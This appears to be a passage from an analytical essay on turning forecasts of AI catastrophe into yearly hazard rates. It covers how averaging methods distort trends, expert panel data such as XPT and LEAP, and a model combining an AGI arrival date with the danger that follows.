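All three forecasters expect the hazard to fall after 2030 and again after 2050. Ana's forecast is the median for 2030 and 2050, but Ben's is the median for 2100, so the hazard implied by the median forecasts rises by a factor of two and a half after 2050.

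If every forecaster's hazard falls over time, the median's average hazard from the start to each date must fall too. In the example, this average is 0.51% a year to 2030, 0.18% to 2050 and 0.15% to 2100, so the false rise appears only between the later dates. In the XPT, the average hazard implied by the superforecasters' median for AI extinction rises with each later date. At least one superforecaster must therefore have expected the hazard to rise, though this doesn't show how many did.

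An analyst can check whether averaging created or hid a trend by converting each forecaster's three probabilities in the released data to hazards, then counting how many forecasters' hazards rise over time and how many fall.

### Why the average of constant risks falls

The mean avoids Ana and Ben's problem, since averaging the probabilities of people who all expect a falling hazard always gives a falling hazard. But it also gives a falling hazard when they all expect a constant one. Suppose half a group believes in a risk of 1% a year for ever, and the other half in 0.01%. The averaged survival probability after t years, and the hazard that follows from it, are:

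S(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.0001t)

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) = (0.01e^(−0.01t) + 0.0001e^(−0.0001t)) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.0001t))

The hazard is 0.505% a year at the end of 2022, halfway between the two rates, and falls to about 0.32% by the end of 2100, 78 years later. The second line is an average of the two rates, weighted by each rate's share of the remaining survival probability. Survival shrinks faster under the 1% rate, so that rate's weight drops from 50% to 32%. The hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the current weights, so it falls faster when the forecasters disagree more.

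This result is well known in the study of lifetimes. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) uses a two-rate mixture to model how long search queries stay popular. In demography, *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin with showing in 1985 that when people have constant but different risks of death, the population's death rate falls because the frailest die first.

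For example, according to *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a fleet of hard drives that mixes models with different constant failure rates appears to suffer from early failures that no individual drive is prone to. The fleet's failure rate does fall, because drives with higher failure rates tend to fail and leave the fleet sooner.

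There is only one world, and if its risk is constant at 1% a year, it will still be 1% in 2100. The fall in the averaged hazard can still correctly describe one person's beliefs. Someone who gives even odds to 1% and 0.01% should estimate the risk for the coming year at 0.505%. If that person learns in 2100 that humanity has survived, the odds should shift to about two to one in favour of the lower rate, because survival was likelier under it. Their estimate for the following year should then be 0.32%. The estimate falls because the person has become more confident that the world was safe all along, even though the world has not become safer.

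*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a paper on programs that learn by trial and error, applies the same idea to a whole range of possible rates, using a result Sozou published in 1998. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to year t is 1/(1 + kt) and the hazard in that year is k/(1 + kt). With a mean of 0.5% a year, the hazard falls from 0.5% at the start to 0.36% after 78 years and 0.25% after 200.

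A group average needs more care, because each member may be certain of their own forecast. If the two halves of the group keep their beliefs and an analyst polls them again in 2100, their yearly rates will still average 0.505%, although the average of their 2022 forecasts implied 0.32% for that date. The analyst can remove the contradiction by giving more weight to the half whose forecast made survival more likely. This treats the group as one person with two hypotheses, which is reasonable, but the resulting fall comes from the reweighting and was not predicted by any forecaster.

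Averaging can hide a rise for the same reason. Suppose the worried half of forecasters expects a risk of 1% a year to 2030, 1.05% from then to 2050 and 1.1% after that, and the other half expects a hundredth of those rates. Everyone expects the annual risk to grow by a tenth, yet the hazard implied by their averaged forecasts falls from 0.50% to 0.48% and then 0.41%.

A recent dispute about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, concerns this point. Researchers plot an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a person needs for it. Several analysts, including Ord, read the curve as showing that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't show this, because tasks of differing difficulty can produce the same curve whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises.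 To tell these apart, Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models, and under assumptions the data can't verify, the runs are evidence against a falling or constant hazard. Zhao cautions that the same result could appear if human working time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

Forecasts are easier to analyze than Zhao's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. Every XPT participant who answered for all three dates provides an individual path of forecasts.

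### Mean, median and geometric mean on the same answers

Many forecasters prefer a third summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The geometric mean of n forecasters' odds is the nth root of their product, which is then converted back to a probability.

Take five forecasters at the end of 2022 who believe in constant hazards of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and exactly zero a year.

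| Summary | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030, per year | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.7% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 0.216% | 0.196% | 0.154% |
| Median | 0.08% | 0.28% | 0.78% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zero left out | 0.26% | 0.91% | 2.7% | 0.032% | 0.033% | 0.036% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zero included | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
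| Geometric mean of odds, zero changed to 1 in a billion | 0.013% | 0.037% | 0.090% | 0.0017% | 0.0012% | 0.0011% |

By 2100 the mean is 16 times the median. The mean's hazard falls by 29%, the median's stays constant, and the hazard from the geometric mean of odds rises slightly if the analyst leaves out the zero. Averaging creates both the fall and the rise. The rising hazard starts at the geometric mean of the four remaining rates, 0.032%, and over a very long time approaches their ordinary mean, 0.28%.

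One answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. If an analyst replaces the zero with a tiny number, the result depends heavily on which number they choose. For 2100, the geometric mean is 0.36% with one in a million, 0.09% with one in a billion and 0.006% with one in a quadrillion. If the analyst uses the same tiny number for all three dates, the hazard also falls by more than a third, because one of the five answers no longer grows with time. Dropping the zero changes the median too. It becomes the midpoint of the second and third highest answers, and the figure for 2100 rises from 0.78% to 4.1%.

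The forecasting group Samotsvety publishes its members' individual forecasts alongside its pooled ones, so averaging methods can be compared on real forecasts. Six members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. They answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group's geometric mean of odds is 9.7%, the median is 13% and the mean is 17.3%. These convert to hazards of 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.9% a year, so the choice of averaging method alone can nearly double the rate. For an alien invasion on the same scale, three members answered 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The geometric mean is 0.00014%, and the mean is about 250 times as high.

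The XPT answers on AI extinction lie between these two cases. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts each participant's forecast for 2100 to a yearly risk. Excluding forecasts of zero, the mean is 0.120%, the median 0.0129% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The highest answer, 3.19% a year, implies that humanity has an 8% chance of reaching 2101, and it accounts for about a sixth of the mean.

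The 0.120% is therefore the starting hazard of an averaged path, if each participant believed in a constant risk. It is too high as an average over the century, because the most pessimistic forecasters count for less in the averaged hazard as the years pass. In the two-rate example, the mean of the yearly rates is 0.505%, but the averaged probability of 27.5% by 2100 converts to only 0.41% a year.

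On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds has been more accurate than the mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds also scored best of the three on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, but those forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, and most extinction estimates are far outside that range.

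There is also a strong argument for the mean, which is the correct probability if exactly one forecaster's view of the world is right and nobody knows whose. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it one in a billion. The mean is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.001%. A government relying on the geometric mean would let one very confident optimist cancel a serious warning, but relying on the mean would ignore whatever the optimist might know, since the mean would be about 5% whether the optimist said one in a thousand or one in a billion. Which error is worse depends on whether the experts are weighing the same evidence or starting from incompatible assumptions, and on AI extinction they seem to be doing some of each.

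### The nearest date has the widest spread

In the same analysis, the yearly risks of extinction from AI by 2100 at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the XPT answers differ by a factor of 489,000. The disagreement is even wider for 2030. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers for 2100 are spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 span roughly ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential-risk experts differ by only one or two orders of magnitude for 2100, but their answers for 2030 are also far apart. Only the public's answers are about equally scattered at every date.

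For a near date, forecasters can disagree about when dangerous AI could exist as well as how dangerous it would be. Two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% can give very different forecasts for 2030 if one thinks dangerous systems can't exist by then.

This makes the first interval hazard the least reliable number in any path. When answers lie that far apart, a few people joining or leaving the group could plausibly move the median tenfold. If the superforecasters' median for 2030 were 0.001% instead of 0.0001%, their hazard for AI extinction would still rise after 2030, but about 12-fold instead of about 120-fold. For the AI experts, a tenfold higher 2030 median would remove most of the steep rise. With a median of 0.2% instead of 0.02%, their first hazard would be 24.5 instead of 2.4 per 100,000 a year, and the next would be 45 instead of 54.

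The mean for 2030 depends almost entirely on the highest answers. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster gave AI a 21.9% chance of causing extinction by 2030. In a group of 88, that answer alone raises the mean to at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the final median. The matching hazard is 30 per 100,000 a year, higher than the median path reaches at any point in the century. A chart of superforecasters' opinions could therefore show almost no risk until 2030 or a substantial risk starting immediately, depending on whether it uses the median or a mean that includes this one answer.

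### Drawing the whole path

Forecasters can also draw the entire distribution over time. In September 2020, participants in an online forum thread did this for existential catastrophe, using a tool that let them assign probability to any period up to 2120 and the rest to "later or never". The average of the first eight distributions gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the riskiest year. If the hazard rate were constant, 19.3% over a century would imply 0.21% a year, which is slightly above the rate implied by Ord's 1 in 6.

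The riskiest year here is the one with the largest share of the probability, as seen from 2020. The hazard rate could peak a little later because it counts only futures in which humanity is still intact. Humanity stays intact throughout in at least 80.7% of futures, so the hazard in any year is at most 24% above the probability drawn for that year. The two peaks should therefore be close together unless the curve is very flat around 2040.

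Drawing a curve has advantages over answering at three dates. The cumulative probability can't fall, which rules out one kind of incoherence, and forecasters see the shape their numbers imply. A curve also shows how the hazard changes between those dates. One participant put 8 percentage points on the 2030s, 11 on the 2040s and only 6 on the rest of the century, which implies hazards of roughly 0.8%, 1.3% and 0.15% a year. Answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would have merged the 2030s and 2040s into a single rate of about 1.1%.

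A drawn curve can also look more precise than the beliefs behind it. One participant noticed that their curve made the 2030s seven times as dangerous as the 2090s, and doubted that they had evidence strong enough to support this. Averaging also blurs the curves, because one forecaster's peak in the 2030s and another's in the 2050s combine into a long, low plateau that neither expects. Participants also chose their own definitions of the catastrophe. At least one dated it to the moment when it became too late to prevent, which puts the risk earlier than the XPT's definition, which counts deaths.

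Eight volunteers from a forum where many readers worry about AI are also a much weaker sample than the XPT's 169 forecasters, and they could see one another's curves. At least four based the timing of the risk on when they expected human-level or superhuman AI. One multiplied a forecast for AGI's arrival by 50% and added a small constant risk for everything else. The peak at 2040 therefore largely reflects when the volunteers expected advanced AI to arrive.

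## AI risk as an arrival date combined with a danger after arrival

The forum volunteer's shortcut of multiplying a forecast for AGI's arrival by 50% also works for surveys. People who worry about AI mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet, so for them the risk in any year depends on how likely such systems are to have arrived and how dangerous they are by then. An analyst with forecasts of both can combine them into a hazard path. Arrival forecasts are also easier to check than extinction forecasts, since people will be alive to see whether they came true.

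### The formula

Let f(s) be the probability that advanced AI arrives in year s, and d(a) the probability that it causes a catastrophe in the year when it is a years old. The hazard in year t is then approximately:

h(t) = f(t) × d(0) + f(t − 1) × d(1) + f(t − 2) × d(2) + …

The hazard from AI in a given year is a sum over the possible arrival years, where each term is the chance that AI arrived in that year times the danger of AI at the age it would have reached. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 2% chance of arriving in each of 2038, 2039 and 2040, and puts the danger at 1% in the year of arrival, 0.5% in the next year, 0.2% in the year after that, and zero from then on. The hazard in 2040 is 2% × 1% + 2% × 0.5% + 2% × 0.2% = 0.034%, or 34 per 100,000.

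The formula does not account for futures already lost to an earlier catastrophe, but correcting for them would change the results below by less than 4%. It also assigns zero risk to AI that falls short of the chosen definition of "advanced", which is a bigger simplification.

### Arrival dates from the 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides arrival dates for AGI in a usable form. Every month, 339 experts answer new questions about AI, as do superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if so, when it will arrive.

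The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the date depends partly on how quickly experts recognise it.

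The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it comes, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives the overall chance that AGI has arrived, which is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in about 2058, later than the median date of 2050 because that date assumes AGI arrives. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

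Calculating the hazard also requires an estimate of the danger after arrival. For illustration, if AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, spread evenly over the ten years after it arrives, the danger is 0.5% a year. If arrival is equally likely in every year between 2039 and 2050, there is an 18% chance that AGI arrived during the ten years up to 2050. The hazard around 2050 is then 18% of 0.5%, or about 90 per 100,000 a year. In the ten years before 2100, the chance of arrival is 5.7%, so the hazard is about 29 per 100,000 a year.

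The same arrival dates can produce very different hazard paths if the danger lasts longer. The table compares the ten-year danger with a danger of 0.1% a year that never ends and one that starts at zero and grows by 0.005 percentage points a year. Hazards are per 100,000 per year.

| End of year | Chance that AGI has arrived | Ten-year danger | Permanent danger | Growing danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
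| 2030 | 7% | 34 | 7 | 1 |
| 2039 | 20% | 73 | 20 | 7 |
| 2050 | 40% | 91 | 40 | 23 |
| 2065 | 60% | 67 | 60 | 61 |
| 2100 | 80% | 29 | 80 | 183 |

If the danger after arrival is brief, the hazard peaks around the years when arrival is most likely. If the danger is permanent, the hazard climbs as arrival becomes more certain and then levels off, here at 80 if AGI never arrives after 2100. If the danger grows with time, perhaps because people hand over more and more control, the hazard rises late.

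The hazard in the table forms a low, wide hump because the arrival date is uncertain, and its peak of 91 would not occur in any actual future. If AGI arrives in 2045 and carries the ten-year danger, the hazard is zero until then, 500 per 100,000 for a decade, and zero again. A forecaster who became sure of the date would have a much taller, narrower peak, even with the same opinion of how dangerous AGI is.

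The uncertainty about dates is wider than these figures show. Each quartile is the median of the experts' answers, so the curve leaves out much of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that such disagreement accounts for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts across LEAP questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Including the disagreement would flatten the hump further.

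The definition may also put arrival too late. A company can build a dangerous system without selling it, and a system can be dangerous while still costing more than five times as much as a person. In LEAP's next wave, some panelists took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

### Catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid progress

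That ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' median forecasts without assuming a scenario.

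| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030, per 100,000 per year | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 17 | 46 | 20 |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 65 | 86 | 62 |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 219 | 206 | 108 |

The hazard rate on the slow path peaks between 2030 and 2050. On the rapid path it is nearly level until 2050 and then halves. The institute summarises the difference as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve.

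The hazard on the rapid path starts surprisingly high. AI reaches the level of the best humans only by 2030 in this scenario, so one would expect less danger before then than in the following twenty years. Perhaps the experts think the transition itself is the most dangerous time, or perhaps 1% was the smallest number that felt right for an alarming scenario. If the median for 2030 had been 0.5%, the hazard would have been 109 before 2030 and 231 in the next two decades.

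Round numbers may also explain part of the drop in hazard after 2050. In both scenarios the probability doubles between 2050 and 2100, from 1% to 2% and from 5% to 10%. That period is twice as long as all the years before it, so the hazard falls. Experts who estimated one scenario and multiplied by five for the other would produce the same pattern whatever they believed about timing.

Comparing the forecasts for all causes with those for AI helps to show how much of the total risk the experts attribute to AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast is a 15% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. With no scenario specified, the medians are 10% and 5%. If AI catastrophes and others are independent, these medians imply a 5.6% chance of a non-AI catastrophe in the rapid case and 5.3% with no scenario, so faster AI progress raises the risk from AI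 but changes the risk from other causes very little.

The institute also calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. In their written reasons, respondents with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, AI and non-AI hazards should not be treated as independent, and splitting the total between them makes little sense.

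LEAP also has forecasts for a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute collected them in two parts, as it did the AGI dates. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050 and, if it happens by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying gives 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, which implies hazards of 3.0% a year to the end of 2031, 5.1% a year for the next four years and 4.0% a year after that. The hazard is highest in the early 2030s even though this event would not require anything close to AGI. Superforecasters gave a higher chance of 70% by 2050.

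*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports far higher probabilities for what looks like a worse event. In a three-round study in late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. A catastrophe meant, for instance, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Each of the 18 risks therefore carries a hazard above 2.1% a year, and if they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. LEAP's experts gave 15.5% by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold but a far lower death threshold. Some of the gap probably comes from judging 24 risks separately, which tends to inflate the total. These figures aren't comparable with the LEAP or XPT forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people.

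### Weighting the scenarios

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress are each conditional on that scenario, so neither gives the overall risk. To combine them, one multiplies each scenario's cumulative probabilities by the chance of that scenario, adds the results for each date, and converts the sums to hazards.

LEAP's experts estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to reality. Their answers don't directly give the weights, which are the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel in 2025, nevertheless presented the results as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. After a commenter pointed out the discrepancy, the institute agreed to correct its wording.

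*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that two experts with very different forecasts could both answer 23%. One is certain that progress will be moderate and gives the rapid scenario almost no chance, but expects 23% of colleagues to see progress as rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone agrees it is rapid. Because panelists choose the "best match", they would also vote for "slow" if AI barely improved by 2030, although even that scenario assumes some contested advances. According to the post, the slow scenario's sentence about household robots fits a Metaculus question that forecasters expected to resolve only in 2032.

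The vote shares may still be fair guesses at the probabilities, and the forecasts made without a scenario can be used to test them. If the shares are right, the moderate scenario must account for the risk that the other two don't. For 2100, the rapid scenario contributes 23% of 10%, or 2.3 percentage points, and the slow one contributes 28% of 2%, or about 0.6. The forecast without a scenario is 5%, so the moderate scenario must contribute the remaining 2.1 points, which implies a 4.4% risk within that scenario. The same calculation gives 0.10% for 2030 and 1.2% for 2050.

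All three results lie between the slow and rapid figures, as they should, so the weights pass this check, but only narrowly. For 2030, the moderate scenario is barely riskier than the slow one, and a weight of 25% on rapid progress would have made it safer. The implied hazards in the moderate scenario are 21, 54 and 66 per 100,000 a year, so the hazard keeps rising after 2050, while it falls in the slow and rapid scenarios. Perhaps moderate progress just postpones the danger. More likely, the pattern comes from calculating with medians, which don't have to add up across scenarios.

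The overall hazard rates of 65, 86 and 62 will go out of date sooner than their horizons suggest, because by the start of 2031 people will know roughly how fast AI progressed. The experts' hazard rate for the next twenty years should then move from 86 to something like 46, 54 or 206, depending on how fast that was.

METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, found in May 2026 that a preview of Mythos succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. LEAP's experts had forecast a best result of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, so AI had made almost all the progress they expected for the year with more than seven months to go. In July a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test.

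The clearest case is in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science covered in *Why would you ruin your career?*

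An AI that does this is more than a capable assistant, so for mental work the slow scenario already seems to describe 2026 poorly, let alone 2030. Physical work is harder to judge, and the rapid scenario requires AI to match the best humans there too. Progress by late 2026 therefore looks moderate or faster. Dropping the slow scenario and keeping the relative probabilities of the other two the same raises the experts' estimated risk of an AI catastrophe only from 5% to 6.2% by 2100, and from 2% to 2.4% by 2050. Being certain of rapid progress would at least double both original estimates.

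### How long do the experts think the danger lasts?

Wave 8 gives the experts' forecasts of arrival dates and Wave 9 their forecasts of catastrophe risk, so one can calculate the danger after arrival that the two imply. Each row of the table assumes a different duration for this danger and sets its size so that the risk by 2100 equals the experts' 5%. The risks by 2030 and 2050 then follow from the arrival dates.

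| How the danger is spread after arrival | Size of the danger | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the moment of arrival | 6.3% | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Evenly over 5 years | 6.4% | 0.20% | 2.3% |
| Evenly over 10 years | 6.5% | 0.10% | 2.0% |
| Evenly over 20 years | 6.7% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Constant for ever | 0.14% a year | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Experts' medians in Wave 9 | | 0.3% | 2% |

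A danger of about 6.5% over the ten years after arrival reproduces the experts' answer for 2050 almost exactly. A permanent danger fits badly because it puts far too little risk before 2050. Only the row with all the danger at arrival gives a risk as high as the experts' answer for 2030, which suggests that they also see some risk from AI that doesn't yet meet the panel's definition of AGI.

The rapid scenario suggests a longer danger. If AI matches the best humans by 2030, a ten-year danger would be over by 2040. Yet the experts still give a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 if none has happened by 2050. Taken at face value, their forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year for the first two decades after arrival and 0.1% a year for at least fifty more. Combining those rates with the Wave 8 arrival dates gives a 5.2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, close to the experts'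 5%, but 0.9% by 2050, less than half their 2%.

The same panel's answers imply a danger that fades within a decade or one that lasts most of a lifetime, depending on which answers are used. A small change in a rounded median would shift the estimate. If the experts had answered 1.5% for 2050 instead of 2%, twenty years would have fitted better than ten. But the answers consistently imply that the danger is greatest soon after arrival.

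### Comparison with 2022

In 2022, the XPT's AI experts forecast the same event, with medians of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. These imply hazards of 43, 239 and 153 per 100,000 a year for the periods ending in those years. When the LEAP experts' more recent forecasts assume no particular scenario, they imply hazards of 65, 86 and 62. Both sets of hazards are highest between 2030 and 2050. The LEAP hazard is about a third of the XPT hazard in that period and about two-fifths of it from 2050 to 2100.

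The XPT and LEAP figures come from different panels, so the difference between them does not show that experts have become less worried. The XPT figures come from about 30 AI experts in a tournament where effective altruists were common, while LEAP's panel is ten times as large and includes economists and industry leaders. The XPT's superforecasters, at 1.2, 36 and 28, were far below both groups. The LEAP experts' hazard before 2030 is about 50% higher than the XPT experts', but their later hazards are much lower. This pattern would fit a 2026 panel that is less alarmed in general but expects powerful AI sooner, which would be reasonable after four years in which AI progress exceeded most forecasts.

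The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, takes the median forecast of four leading AI models every day or so. On 10 September the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These probabilities imply annual hazards of 10 per 100,000 in the first year, 139 for the rest of the period to 2030, 286 between 2030 and 2050, and 139 from 2050 to 2100. The hazard rises fourteenfold after the first year, which a forecast starting at 2030 would not show.

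The models' answers for 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the XPT's AI experts, and more than double those of the 2026 panel. The models may have learned from the published XPT figures, so this agreement is weak evidence for either set of forecasts. The models' answers also vary, with Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. Like the human experts, the models expected risk to come sooner if AI improved faster. When each model assumed that progress over the next six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

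### A change in the path and a change of mind

A hazard path comes from forecasts made at one time for several dates, whereas a revision is a change between forecasts made at different times for the same date. A forecaster who says in 2022 that the risk will be higher in 2040 than in 2025 is predicting a rising path. If the same forecaster raises their 2040 estimate in 2026, that is a revision, and the new path may rise, fall or stay flat. Plotting a 2022 forecast for 2030 and a 2026 forecast for 2050 on one line would mix the two and could show a trend that no forecaster predicted.

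*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the forecasts of 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters, who answered twice in 2023. The concerned group lowered its forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's average hazard fell from about 0.37% to 0.29% a year, although nobody in that group had said that the world would become safer with time.

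Forecasters have revised arrival dates much more than this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for even odds of high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year later gave 2047, which is 13 years earlier. Such surveys have well-documented problems, however. Different wordings of the same question produce substantially different dates, and researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part.

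LEAP can follow the same people over time, which removes some of these doubts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. However, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, and 11% went down by more than a point.

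The arrival-and-danger formula shows how such a revision changes a path. Take the Wave 8 dates and the illustrative 5% danger over ten years, and suppose the experts halved the time to every date. The median arrival date, if AGI comes, would move from 2050 to 2038, while their estimates of the danger and of the 80% chance that AGI comes would stay the same.

| Arrival dates | Risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
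|---|---|---|---|
| As in Wave 8 | 0.08% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Twice as close | 0.16% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The risk by 2030 and by 2050 roughly doubles, but the risk by 2100 hardly changes, because nearly all the arrivals in the original forecast were already early enough to count toward the 2100 figure. If a forecaster gives only that figure, readers can therefore miss a large change in the forecaster's view of timing. If the figures for all three dates rise by the same factor, the more likely explanation is that the forecaster now thinks AI is more dangerous.

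### Forecasts from people who expect AGI soon

The shape of the path matters most for people who expect AGI within a few years. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered questions about risk and timing and agreed to share their answers. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 25% chance of AGI was 2030, and for a 50% chance it was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, which makes its definition stricter in that respect than LEAP's.

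A 25% risk by 2100, spread evenly, comes to 0.39% a year. But these respondents presumably expect most of the danger to come from AGI. The table assumes that AGI is certain to arrive well before 2100 and that all of the 25% comes from it.

| When the danger strikes | Risk by end of 2030 | By end of 2033 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031–2033 | 2034–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the century | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
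| At the moment AGI arrives | 6.3% | 12.5% | 1.32% | 2.30% | 0.23% |
| Evenly over ten years after arrival | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.31% | 0.97% | 0.37% |

If the danger comes at arrival, half of the century's risk falls before 2034, and the hazard in the early 2030s is six times the century's average. If the danger is instead spread over the ten years after arrival, the hazard in the early 2030s is still more than twice the average. Reading "25% by 2100" as a steady risk would therefore underestimate the hazard in those years by more than half.

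The risk path respondents have in mind is probably more front-loaded than the medians suggest, because those with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). It is also unclear how bad an outcome the 25% describes. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad, while another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

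The bigger problem is selection bias among the respondents. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, and people who think AGI is far off have less reason to, so the answers lean towards both early arrival and high danger. Critics of the survey added that the guests came largely from one cluster of opinion within the field. The LEAP experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date about 25 years later than the survey's respondents do.

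The same split explains a forecast that drew wide attention in September 2026, when Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures and that their precision makes them seem more authoritative than they are. The article also restates the estimate as a risk "by 2030", which raises the rate implied by a 10% risk from 1.05% a year over ten years to 2.4% a year through the end of 2030.

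The formula gives the danger after arrival needed for a 10% risk within a decade. On the LEAP experts' dates, AGI has about a 15% chance of arriving by September 2036, so it would need a two-in-three chance of killing everyone almost immediately. On the safety leaders' dates, the chance of arrival by then is above 50%, so a 20% chance or less would be enough. Most of the disagreement about the next ten years could therefore be about when AGI will arrive.

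The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has stated a forecast as a danger after arrival. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes his guess of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Such a forecast doesn't need revising when arrival dates change, and anyone can combine it with their own dates. Combined with the LEAP experts' dates, it gives about a 15% chance that most humans die by 2100, with the hazard peaking at about 0.36% a year around 2050. With the safety leaders' dates, the peak would come in the 2030s.

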